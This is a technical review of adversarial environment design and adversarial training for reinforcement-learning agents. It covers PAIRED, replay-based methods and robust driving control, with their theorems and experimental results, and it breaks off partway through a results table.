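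Regret also tends to produce maps in a useful order, from easier to harder. *PAIRED*, a blog post by Jaques and Dennis (2021), explains this by starting with a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails everywhere. With a limit of 250 steps, a map that the antagonist solves in 25 steps has a regret of 0.91, while one that takes 125 steps has a regret of 0.55. The adversary therefore gets the most reward by building the easiest map on which the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist has learned that map, its regret there falls, and the adversary has to build something harder. This argument depends on the reward for speed, because if every success scored the same, an easy map and a hard one would have equal regret.

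### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and the environment adversary are *jointly* a best response to the protagonist. The second condition means that no other combination of map and antagonist would give a higher regret. The proof treats the antagonist and the environment adversary as a single player who chooses both the map and the antagonist's policy. That player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem applies.

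A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that the protagonist learns to navigate, because it rules out only gains from one player changing alone. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can turn corners, and the adversary builds only straight corridors, which both run perfectly. The regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, is then 0. If the adversary alone switches to a maze with a corner, both agents fail and the regret is still 0. If the antagonist alone learns to turn corners, it gains nothing in a straight corridor. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist fails in every maze with a corner. The regret would rise only if the adversary and the antagonist changed together.

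Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every map. If it did worse on some map, the adversary would gain by switching to that map. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that the adversary can no longer train the protagonist once the antagonist stops improving.

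Some experiments support the joint condition. In one variant of PAIRED, whichever of two agents was doing better acted as the antagonist. Another variant used populations of agents and adversaries. Both prevent the adversary from coordinating with a fixed antagonist, and both did worse than the original PAIRED, though still better than minimax training and domain randomisation on the hardest mazes. They also estimated regret differently, so the loss of coordination may not be the only cause.

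A second theorem describes when a minimax regret policy solves every solvable map. It requires a clear line between success and failure. All successful returns must lie between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ and all failures between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, with

$$S_{\max} - S_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{\max} - F_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max}.$$

The gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must therefore be larger than the range of rewards among successes, and larger than the range among failures. At least one policy must also succeed on every map where success is possible. When these conditions hold, every minimax regret policy also succeeds on every such map.

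Let $C = S_{\min} - F_{\max}$ be the gap between the lowest return for success and the highest return for failure. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret below $C$ on every map, because its return falls in the same range as the best achievable return. A policy that fails on a solvable map has regret of at least $C$ there, so it cannot minimize maximum regret.

Dennis and colleagues give two small examples in which minimax training and domain randomisation select less useful policies than minimax regret does. In the first, one policy scores 0 on both of two maps, and another scores 100 on the first map and −1 on the second. Minimax training selects the policy that never succeeds, because its worst score is 1 point higher. That policy's largest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best score available on a map, is 100, compared with 1 for the other policy. In the second example,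 where a score of 75 or more counts as a success, one policy scores 75 on all five maps, and each of five others scores 100 on four maps and 0 on the remaining one. Domain randomisation selects one of those five, because it averages 80, even though it fails on one map. Minimax regret selects the policy that always succeeds, because its largest regret is 25 instead of 100.

The maze reward does not meet the theorem's conditions. Successful agents score anywhere from 0.1 to almost 1, a range of nearly 0.9, but the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than failure. An agent may not know whether the goal is close or far away. One policy searches the distant area first. It scores 0.3 if the goal is there, which is the best possible, but only 0.15 if the goal is close. A second policy searches nearby first. It scores 0.95 if the goal is close, but runs out of time and scores 0 if the goal is far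 away. The first policy always succeeds, but its maximum regret is 0.8. The second policy's maximum regret is only 0.3, so it ranks higher under minimax regret even though it fails on a solvable map.

A smaller bonus for speed, such as a score of $1 - 0.4M/T$, would satisfy the conditions on the reward and still favour easy maps. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee with the same condition on rewards in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Both theorems also apply only once the players have reached an equilibrium or a minimax regret policy, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

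### Tests on new mazes

The maze experiments used a 15-by-15 grid with a wall around the edge, which left 169 free cells. The adversary saw the whole map as it built it. It placed the agent, then the goal, then 50 blocks, one at a time. A block placed on an occupied cell had no effect, so a maze could contain fewer than 50. The protagonist and the antagonist saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction they were facing. Their networks had memory, which an agent needs to search a maze it can only partly see.

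The way the adversary placed objects strongly affected how well agents learned. When it went through all 169 cells in order and chose what to put in each, agents solved mazes with shortest paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version that Dennis and colleagues adopted. They suspect that an untrained adversary working cell by cell produced too many impossible mazes. If neither agent ever succeeds, the regret is always 0 and the adversary gets no guidance towards solvable maps. PAIRED therefore still needs a designer that sometimes builds a solvable maze by chance.

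Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with two other training methods. Minimax training used the same kind of adversary but no antagonist, and domain randomisation placed the agent, goal and blocks at random. During training, PAIRED's agents solved mazes with increasingly long paths. Minimax agents progressed about as far as agents trained on random maps, even with a population of three adversaries and three agents.

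They then tested zero-shot transfer on six types of map. Two varied the number of randomly placed blocks, and the others were Four Rooms, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze. The last three had long routes that people had designed to be difficult. For each method, they trained agents from five random seeds and gave each agent ten trials per map, or 50 trials in total. On the two hardest maps, the success rates were:

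| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax training | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on the maps with different numbers of blocks, although minimax training was clearly worse with 50 blocks. PAIRED's advantage grew as the maps got harder. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the structures its adversary built, which often looked like maze corridors from the agent's limited viewpoint. Random placement rarely produces such structures. Jaques and Dennis later wrote that only PAIRED solved Labyrinth or Maze, but the paper's figures show minimax agents succeeding in 10% of Labyrinth trials.

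These percentages are less precise than they would be with 50 independent trials, because each of the five trained agents was tested ten times. PAIRED's 18% on Maze is 9 successes out of 50, which could all have come from one agent. Dennis and colleagues also chose the training settings partly by using a validation set that included a different maze and a different labyrinth. The settings therefore suited maps of that kind, although the agents never trained on the test maps. Later experiments repeated the comparison on more mazes, and Mead and colleagues report that methods that select and replay random maps tend to do better than trained designers such as PAIRED's.

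The test doesn't measure how well agents withstand an attacker, only how well they cope with unfamiliar mazes, because people drew the hard test maps beforehand without adapting them to the agents' weaknesses. A test like the one in the previous section would freeze the protagonist and train a new designer to find the solvable maze where the protagonist does worst. PAIRED's agents failed in 60% of Labyrinth trials and 82% of Maze trials even without such a search, so their worst-case performance is probably very poor.

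### A one-legged robot

In a second experiment, Dennis and colleagues replaced the mazes with the simulated one-legged hopper that Pinto and colleagues had used for RARL. The adversary applied extra torque to the hopper's joints. It received only the time step as input, not the robot's position, and in PAIRED it applied the same torques to the protagonist and the antagonist.

After 100 rounds of training without an adversary, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's own to equal strength over 300 rounds, then kept it at that level. The minimax adversary drove the agent's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength available but kept the task solvable, because it received no reward when both agents fell over.

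The researchers then changed the robot's mass and friction. The PAIRED agent coped better than the minimax agent, which performed poorly. This result shows what can happen when the limit on a minimax adversary's force is too high, but not that PAIRED beats a minimax method with a well-chosen limit. As in the mazes, the final test involved no new attacker.

### Maps that defeat both agents

The antagonist is also a learning agent, and it may fail on a map that a better agent could solve. The estimated regret is then 0, as it is when the goal is walled off. In a maze where every move has a predictable result, even the antagonist's best attempt cannot beat the best possible policy, so the estimate cannot exceed the true regret on average. A high estimate therefore shows that the protagonist has something to learn on a map, but a low one may mean only that both agents have the same weakness.

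*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of PAIRED and instead tries to learn which conditions are solvable. Its tasks require only that the agent stay safe, for instance by not hitting the car ahead, but no driver could do so in some conditions, such as at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. If the simulator has no randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is solvable, but a failed run doesn't prove it unsolvable, because the policy may not be good enough yet. The researchers therefore trust every recorded success, give less weight to failures, and keep sending the agent back to conditions it has not yet solved.

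Their policies stayed safe in over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than those of the best existing method. The comparison also shows that minimax training is sometimes useful. In three of five environments, RARL was second best at learning to handle conditions where domain randomisation failed. However, it was the worst at retaining the ability to handle easy conditions, which it lost as training became unstable.

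Lanier and colleagues dealt with impossible maps by penalising the adversary for choosing them. A map counts as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least $\lambda$ on it. The agent's return in the game becomes

$$U^{\lambda}(\pi, \theta) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if no policy can reach } \lambda \text{ on } \theta, \\ U(\pi, \theta) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large positive number. The adversary's reward is the negative of this, so an impossible map costs it more than any feasible one. Among feasible maps, it still looks for the one with the lowest return, not the one with the highest regret.

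Their test comes closer to measuring a worst case than the fixed mazes do. They trained agents for each objective with PSRO, the population method of Lanctot and colleagues, and measured each agent's return on the worst feasible map. In Lava World, with $\lambda = -10$, the feasible goals were those on the platform. Unlike minimax training, regret training mostly used these goals, but not in the proportions that would prepare the agent for the worst of them. The agent trained with the penalty had a higher worst-case return. In three simulated walking and running tasks with random pushes, regret training prepared agents well for the worst feasible case under some values of $\lambda$ and poorly under others.

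The experiment compared the objectives under the same training method and did not test PAIRED's own training loop. The penalty requires someone to choose $\lambda$ and the program to train a separate agent on each candidate map to estimate whether the map is feasible. If that agent fails to learn a difficult but solvable map, the program penalises the adversary for choosing it, and the protagonist loses the chance to practise on it.

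## Which maze results held up in later experiments?

PAIRED's guarantee holds only at an equilibrium that training may never reach, so researchers have kept testing whether agents trained for minimax regret navigate well, mostly on the same 15-by-15 mazes. Training on high-regret maps held up better than PAIRED's method of training a designer to produce them. When researchers repeated the comparison, agents trained on the designer's maps did worse than agents trained on random maps.

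### Replaying random maps instead of designing them

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* gets rid of the network that builds mazes. It starts from an existing method, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which generates maps at random and returns to the ones that look most useful. The paper's modified version, robust PLR, works as follows:

1. Start with an untrained agent and an empty store, which in the maze experiments holds up to 4,000 maps.
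2. Half the time, generate a random map and let the agent attempt it without learning from the attempt. The other half, draw a map from the store and train the agent on it.
3. Estimate the agent's regret on that map.
4. Add a new map to the store if there is room, or if its estimate beats that of the stored map least likely to come up again. For a map already in the store, update the estimate.
5. Return to step 2.

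Draws from the store favour maps with high estimated regret and maps that the agent has not attempted for a while.

There is no antagonist, so the program needs another way to estimate regret. In the mazes it used

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever had on that map and $V(s_t)$ is the return that its network predicts at step $t$. If the goal is walled off, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and a well-trained network predicts about 0, so the map scores close to nothing. A second estimate, the positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceeded the network's predictions.

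Ordinary PLR also trains the agent on the new random maps. The paper models this as a game between the agent and two teachers. With probability $p$ the agent's map comes from a teacher that maximises regret, and otherwise from one that picks at random. At an equilibrium of this game, the agent may accept a worse maximum regret in exchange for better results on typical random maps. If all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, its maximum regret exceeds the smallest possible one by at most

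$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p).$$

Maze returns lie between 0 and 1, and the experiments used $p = 0.5$, which makes the bound 1. Regret cannot exceed 1 in these mazes, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a small game that the paper constructs, random training half the time does raise the agent's maximum regret, from 0.5 to almost 0.75.

If the agent learns only from replayed maps, the random teacher no longer influences it and the bound falls to 0. Training on half as much data therefore gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee still assumes that the regret estimates are correct and that training reaches an equilibrium, which the paper does not prove. The store can hold only randomly generated maps, so the method would struggle where useful maps are very rare.

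The main maze experiments allowed at most 25 blocks per maze and trained each agent for 250 million steps. An agent that reached the goal scored 1 minus the fraction of the time limit it had used. These are the average scores over ten training runs:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of eight test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
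| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the last row, robust PLR received as many training updates as ordinary PLR did in 250 million steps. With the number of updates equal, robust PLR's lead over ordinary PLR and domain randomisation was statistically significant. One agent trained with robust PLR had learned to solve mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall.

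Dennis and colleagues found PAIRED clearly ahead of domain randomisation on the hardest mazes, but in later experiments it beat domain randomisation on Labyrinth and did worse on average. One reason is probably the number of blocks. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the original study let PAIRED's designer place 50 blocks but gave domain randomisation only 25. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse. Random mazes with that many blocks contain many corridors and dead ends, and after 500 million steps, agents trained on them succeeded in nearly every attempt on most of the test mazes. PAIRED was also the slowest method, taking about 160 hours to train for 250 million steps, compared with 100 for PLR and 40 for domain randomisation.

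These scores are probably somewhat too high for all the methods, because the researchers chose training settings by testing agents on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, which are three of the eight test mazes.

### The same methods on a toy car

The paper repeated the comparison in CarRacing, a simple single-car game in which the agent sees the car from above and controls its steering, accelerator and brake. Each map is a closed track, drawn as a smooth curve through 12 points. Driving over the whole track earns a reward of 1,000, and each time step subtracts 0.1.

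After 5 million training steps, the agents drove on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, whose shapes are too complicated for 12 points to describe. The average returns were:

| Training method | Average return on 20 tracks |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 341 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 534 |

PAIRED failed badly here because its designer found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist fell behind and never recovered. The designer could keep earning regret from easy tracks that only the antagonist could drive, so the tracks became simpler instead of harder. By the end, the protagonist could no longer drive the game's original tracks, which are simpler than the Formula One copies.

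Random tracks were a much stronger baseline than random mazes. The car earns points continuously, so even a poor driver gets some guidance, while an agent in a maze earns nothing until it finds the goal. Some random tracks also contain hairpin bends like those on the real circuits.

Robust PLR's average was higher than the 477 points of AttentionAgent, a published agent with a more elaborate network and far longer training. The comparison is weaker than the averages suggest because it includes only one trained copy of AttentionAgent, which outscored robust PLR on 10 of the 20 tracks. The result supports choosing training maps by estimated regret for a toy car as well as for a maze. But like the earlier maze tests, the driving tests used unfamiliar maps, not an attacker.

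### A re-test of PAIRED and attempts to repair it

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, asked whether PAIRED's poor results came from its objective or from the way its designer learns. The designer receives a single reward for the whole maze, and only after placing every block. Both agents also keep changing, so a maze that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn nothing later. The designer often settled too early on a narrow range of mazes. Many were nearly empty, and the protagonist learned little about navigation in them.

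The re-test compared PAIRED with robust PLR and with ACCEL, a method that Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues had introduced in 2022. ACCEL keeps a store of maps as PLR does, but it also edits them:

1. Train the agent on a map from the store.
2. Make a few random changes to a stored map, such as adding or removing walls.
3. Let the agent attempt the edited map, and estimate its regret there.
4. Keep the edited map if the estimate is high enough.

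A useful maze can therefore develop over many small edits, whereas PLR has to wait until one appears at random.

In one setting, each training maze had between 0 and 60 blocks. Agents then faced 12 test mazes, with 100 attempts per maze for each of five trained agents. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 21% of attempts on average and ACCEL's in 61%. The gap was widest on the test called Maze, where PAIRED's agents succeeded in 1% of attempts and ACCEL's in 79%. ACCEL trained for 400 million steps and PAIRED for 250 million, although PAIRED made more updates to its networks.

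Mediratta and colleagues then tried three repairs. The first adds a reward for entropy, which keeps the designer and the agents exploring for longer. The second has the protagonist regularly imitate the antagonist so that it does not fall too far behind to catch up. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The third replaces the trained designer with ACCEL's random editing but still uses the two agents to estimate regret.

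| Training and test | PAIRED | PAIRED with entropy reward | Best mix of entropy and imitation | Replay method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with 25 blocks, success rate | 24% | 45% | 59% (entropy, one-way imitation) | 64% (robust PLR) |
| Mazes with 0–60 blocks, success rate | 21% | 52% | 52% (entropy alone) | 61% (ACCEL) |
| CarRacing, return on 20 tracks | 26 | 498 | 641 (entropy, two-way imitation) | 531 (robust PLR) |

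The entropy reward helped everywhere, which suggests that much of the trouble came from how the designer learned rather than from regret as an objective. But a different combination worked best in each row. Imitation without the entropy reward lowered the success rate in the 25-block mazes from 24% to 18%. Even with the entropy reward, PAIRED's success rate on Maze was only 19% in the 0–60 setting. Anyone applying PAIRED to a new task would have to find the right combination by experiment, and Mediratta and colleagues found theirs partly by testing on three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 tracks.

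Small gaps between methods in these experiments mean little. In a later comparison with ten trained agents instead of five, ACCEL averaged 75% in the 0–60 setting, up from 61%, and its success rate on a maze called Maze2 was 85%, up from 33%. PAIRED with random editing and one-way imitation averaged 79% there, roughly matching ACCEL, but this version no longer had a trained map designer.

### Learning can stall once the maximum regret is as low as possible

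Two papers from 2024 question the regret objective and how these methods estimate it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) begins with two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal at the left end of the T and the other with the goal at the right end. The agent cannot tell which maze it is in. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. Guessing earns 0 on average and the best possible return is 1, so the agent's regret is 1 and training cannot reduce it.

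Suppose the designer can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent scores at most 0.9 and so has a regret of at most 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will always choose the T-mazes. The agent guesses, its maximum regret stays at 1, and the two are at equilibrium. The agent may be unable to solve any ordinary maze, but it still has a minimax regret policy, because its regret in those mazes is at most 0.9, below the maximum of 1. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

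The grid with two gaps has the same property on a smaller scale. The agent does not know which gap is closed, so its regret on that pair of maps cannot fall below 1.5. A designer would then have no reason to offer any other map where the agent's regret was only 1.

This is consistent with the second theorem in PAIRED's paper, which gives conditions under which minimax regret policies solve every solvable map. The theorem applies only if a single policy can succeed on all those maps, and no policy can reliably succeed in both T-mazes.

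The remedy, called ReMiDi, solves a series of games:

1. Train the agent and a designer until the agent's maximum regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the maps this designer uses.
3. Train a new designer on the remaining maps, and let the agent learn only in situations that it can tell apart from the earlier ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the maps that are left.

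At equilibrium in each game, the agent keeps its original guarantee, and its maximum regret on the remaining maps can only fall or stay the same. It may not reach the lowest regret possible on those maps, because some of them may at first look like a T-maze, and while they do, the agent has to behave as it did before.

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR in two experiments, and ReMiDi did better in both. They gave both methods the true regret, so poor estimates could not explain a failure. In one experiment, the designer could choose T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on them, and its agents did poorly in ordinary test mazes. In the other, the designer could blindfold the agent. Robust PLR's agents were blindfolded in almost all of their training mazes, but they still solved many of the test mazes.

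The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some rounds the agent sees the answer, and in others the answer is hidden and the stakes are ten times higher. The ReMiDi and robust PLR agents both achieved the lowest possible maximum regret. When the answer was hidden, both guessed and were right about one time in 64. When it was visible, the ReMiDi agent always chose correctly, while the robust PLR agent, which had hardly ever trained on such rounds, failed.

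Experiments with four simulated walking robots gave similar results. The designer could choose a walking task or a guessing task with large rewards and penalties. In tests of undisturbed walking after training, ReMiDi's agents scored between 193 and 344, depending on the robot, while robust PLR's agents scored between −50 and 126.

All these experiments deliberately include maps with unavoidable regret, and Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Ordinary mazes contain some unavoidable regret, because an agent that sees only a few cells must sometimes search in the wrong direction, but one policy can still do well in most of them. The objection matters more for robots that often have to act without crucial information. ReMiDi is also hard to apply to such robots, because it requires knowing which observations could arise on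 which maps. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but an engineer with a realistic simulator usually could not.

### Do the regret estimates pick the right maps?

In the second paper, *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined which maps PLR and ACCEL actually replay. They built a navigation task, JaxNav, that resembles real robot navigation more closely than the grid mazes do. A square robot, half a metre wide, crosses an 11-by-11-metre map in which walls cover up to 60% of the space. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner that reaches 6 metres, and it receives the direction of its goal. Its policy sets a turning speed and a forward speed of up to 1 metre per second, but limits on acceleration prevent it from stopping or turning instantly. The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision.

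On a solvable map where every success earns about the same reward, regret is roughly proportional to the agent's failure rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises. Rutherford and colleagues took an agent trained with PLR, collected 2,500 maps spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%, and calculated both common estimates on each. The estimate based on the highest past return rose slightly with the success rate. The positive value loss was somewhat more informative, but so noisy that maps the agent had already mastered often ranked alongside useful ones.

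They explain that the network predicts returns badly when the robot sees so little of the map. Suppose an agent always gets a return of 0.9 on a map, but its network predicts only 0.6 because the goal could be behind any of several walls. The first estimate then scores the map 0.3, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. On a map the agent has never solved, its highest past return is 0, so the map gets no positive score even if a better agent could solve it.

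The stored maps were mostly easy. When both methods used the first estimate, the agent's success rate on the median stored map, averaged over training, was 98% for PLR and nearly 100% for ACCEL.

Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing maps by *learnability* instead, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the agent's success rate on the map. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and it is 0 on maps that the agent always or never solves. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly tests the current agent on thousands of random maps, keeps those with the highest learnability and trains mainly or entirely on them. The agent succeeded about 60% of the time on the maps that the method kept.

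They also tested an idealised method that chose solvable maps by their failure rate, $1-p$, which closely approximates true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, it did about as well as Sampling for Learnability, so the evidence counts against the estimates of regret rather than regret itself. When the method could also choose unsolvable maps, it performed poorly, as one would expect from minimax training, because an unsolvable map has a failure rate of 100%.

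The two 2024 papers reach different conclusions about true regret because their tasks differ. In the T-mazes, the agent lacks information it needs, so high regret does not mean it can learn anything. In JaxNav, the robot knows the direction of the goal, so most of its regret probably comes from skills it has not learned yet.

Sampling for Learnability applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment, and it needs a simulator fast enough for many extra trials. It also has no equilibrium guarantee. The method does not select maps that the agent never solves, which are the ones an attacker would look for, because their learnability is zero. It can select such a map only after the agent starts to succeed there by chance.

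### Testing agents on their own worst maps

Rutherford and colleagues also tested each agent on its worst maps. They generated 10,000 random solvable maps, ran each agent ten times on every map, and selected the small percentage where it succeeded least often. They then ran the agent on those maps again and reported the new success rate. The second run matters because an agent may have failed on some of those maps only through bad luck.

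In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 maps, but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on each agent's own worst maps. In the grid mazes, most methods performed similarly on the usual hand-drawn mazes and differed more on their worst random ones. With four robots on the JaxNav map, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than domain randomisation, and Sampling for Learnability did better than all three. These robots share part of their reward, so none of them is an adversary.

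This is closer to an attack than the earlier maze tests, but it only selects the worst of a random sample. No attacker improves the maps by studying how the agent fails. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to place 25 blocks in the 169 free cells of the standard maze. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly reveal a weakness that affects one map in a thousand, but it has a 99% chance of missing one that affects one map in a million.

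A fresh-attacker test would instead freeze the trained maze agent and repeatedly redesign the map to defeat it, for example with ACCEL's editing loop, using a path-finding program to reject unsolvable maps. The original PAIRED experiments, the re-tests of 2021 and 2023, and the experiments by Rutherford and colleagues all lacked such a test. Their success rates could therefore be far higher than the same agents would achieve against someone who redesigned the map after training.

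## What happens when the adversary disturbs a simulated car's controls or sensors?

An adversary can interfere with the vehicle instead of the map, either by shifting the steering and accelerator away from the driving policy's commands or by falsifying the sensor readings the policy relies on. Researchers have tried both in driving simulators, and they disagree about how to reward the adversary. In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the driver loses, which can include points for speed and comfort as well as safety. The alternative is to give the adversary a separate reward, such as points only when the car crashes.

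### A lane change with disturbed controls

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) compares two training methods on one driving task. In RARL, the driver and adversary take turns to train. In neural fictitious self-play, each learns a response to the other's average behaviour. The ego vehicle, the simulated car that the policy drives, starts in the middle lane of a straight three-lane road at 10 metres per second. It has 10 seconds to reach a randomly chosen lane, which may be the one it is already in. The road has no other traffic, so a "collision" in this study means that the car left the road.

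The driver's policy sets the acceleration and steering 20 times a second, up to 3 m/s² and 20 degrees either way. The adversary can add a disturbance of up to 20% of each maximum, or 0.6 m/s² and 4 degrees. The driver's reward depends mainly on its position. It gets 3 points per step within 5 centimetres of the centre of the target lane, while speed adds at most half a point. Harsh acceleration and steering reduce the reward slightly, and leaving the road subtracts 5 points and ends the trial.

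One version of the game used a zero-sum reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done. Ma and colleagues report three failures under this reward. Some drivers became so cautious that they performed poorly. Others failed early in training, never recovered and settled on a bad policy. The adversary almost always pushed as hard as it could, because that disrupted the car most. The driver adapted to these predictable full-strength pushes and coped badly with other disturbances.

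The last of these is a failure to reach equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy would earn at least the game's value against milder pushes too.

### Rewarding the adversary for restraint

Ma and colleagues' remedy was to give the adversary a second source of reward:

$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c.$$

Here $r_1$ is the driver's reward and $r_c$ is a bonus of 3 points for each of the two controls on which the push stays below the limit. The resulting game is called *semi-competitive*. Early in training, the driver does badly however hard the adversary pushes, so the adversary does best to push gently and collect the bonus. As the driver improves, gentle pushes stop hurting it, and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do damage. Ideally, the adversary learns to cause failures with as little force as possible, and these are also the failures the driver can most easily learn to recover from.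 *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* has a similar aim, and restrains its adversary so that training gets harder in stages.

The adversary earns the same bonus for any push below the limit, whether at 1% of the limit or 99%. The bonus encourages restraint only because the adversary draws each push at random from a bell curve around an average it chooses. If the curve's standard deviation is a fifth of the limit, an adversary that sets its average at 80% of the limit reaches the limit in about 16% of draws and loses the bonus each time. If it sets its average at the limit, it loses the bonus half the time. A more precise adversary could push at 99% every time and keep every bonus.

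The study compared five policies: one from ordinary reinforcement learning, and one from each combination of the two methods and the two rewards. Each policy drove 500 trials per test. The researchers measured the share of trials in which the car left the road, and the average points per trial without the penalty for doing so. Only fictitious self-play with the bonus clearly improved on ordinary training:

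| Test | Self-play with the bonus | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances that cluster at the limit | No failures | Almost as safe, but points fell faster |
| New attacker trained against the frozen policy | No failures, about 400 points | Safe at first, then much worse as the attacker learned |
| Steering that can turn only 4.5 degrees per step | Fewer failures, slightly fewer points | More failures, slightly more points |
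| Different distances between the axles | Fewer failures, slightly fewer points | More failures, slightly more points |

The steering limit comes from a real test vehicle, which turned its wheels more slowly than the training simulator assumed. Ma and colleagues built this limit into the simulator but did not use the policy to drive the vehicle.

These results only partly support the semi-competitive reward. With the bonus, RARL's drivers left the road less often under the new attacker, but across all the tests both RARL versions did poorly on safety and points, as did self-play without the bonus. The evidence therefore favours only self-play with the bonus. It also appears to rest on a single trained network per combination of method and reward, and 500 trials of one network don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Ma and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by trying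 several values, but they report no similar search for a better force limit in the zero-sum game.

The smaller batches in adversarial training may also explain some of the poor results. Each update used a batch of 400, compared with 4,000 in ordinary training. If batch sizes are measured in time steps, 400 is only two full-length trials, which would make learning very noisy.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the bonus and the averaging bring the players closer to equilibrium, but they did not measure this. The driver used its best-response network against the new attacker. Robinson's theorem on fictitious play does not explain why this network did well, because the theorem covers neither that network nor games that are not zero-sum.

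### IGCARL: an adversary that plans a crash

Several years later, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Beijing Jiaotong University dropped the link between the two rewards altogether in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. They object that a zero-sum adversary may learn to make the ride slow or uncomfortable instead of dangerous. They also object to adversaries that choose each disturbance for its immediate effect, because a series of small errors can build up to a crash several seconds later. Their method is Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (IGCARL).

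The task is an unprotected left turn, in which the car has to cross oncoming traffic without a signal that holds the traffic back. It runs in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. The policy controls only the acceleration, up to 7.6 m/s² either way, and the top speed is 15 m/s. It receives the car's own speed and heading, together with the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the attack works as follows:

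1. The adversary sees the true readings and picks the acceleration it would like the car to use.
2. A search of 50 small steps looks for false readings that bring the driver's choice as close as possible to that acceleration. No reading may change by more than a limit $\epsilon$.
3. The driver acts on the false readings.
4. The adversary earns 1 point if the car collides and nothing otherwise.

The search uses the gradients of the driver's network, so a real attacker would need a copy of that network and access to the readings.

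The driver earns $v/v_{\max} - c$ per step, where $v$ is its speed and $c$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. It trains under two constraints. The adversary's estimate of future collisions must stay below 0.01 for the actions the driver takes on true readings, and the average squared difference between the driver's actions on true and false readings must also stay below 0.01. The training program enforces these constraints with penalties that grow while the driver violates the constraints.

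There is some theoretical reason for the second constraint. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved an upper limit on the extra harm that one false reading can cause. The limit is proportional to the size of the change in the reading and to how sharply the policy's action probabilities respond to that change.

Fan and colleagues compared IGCARL with several other drivers over 200 trials each. PPO and SAC are ordinary reinforcement learning methods. SAC_Lag and FNI add safety measures but do not train under attack. DARRL trains against an adversary that also tries to cause collisions, but one step at a time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car completed the turn, and nearly all the other trials ended in a collision:

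| Driver | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.03$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
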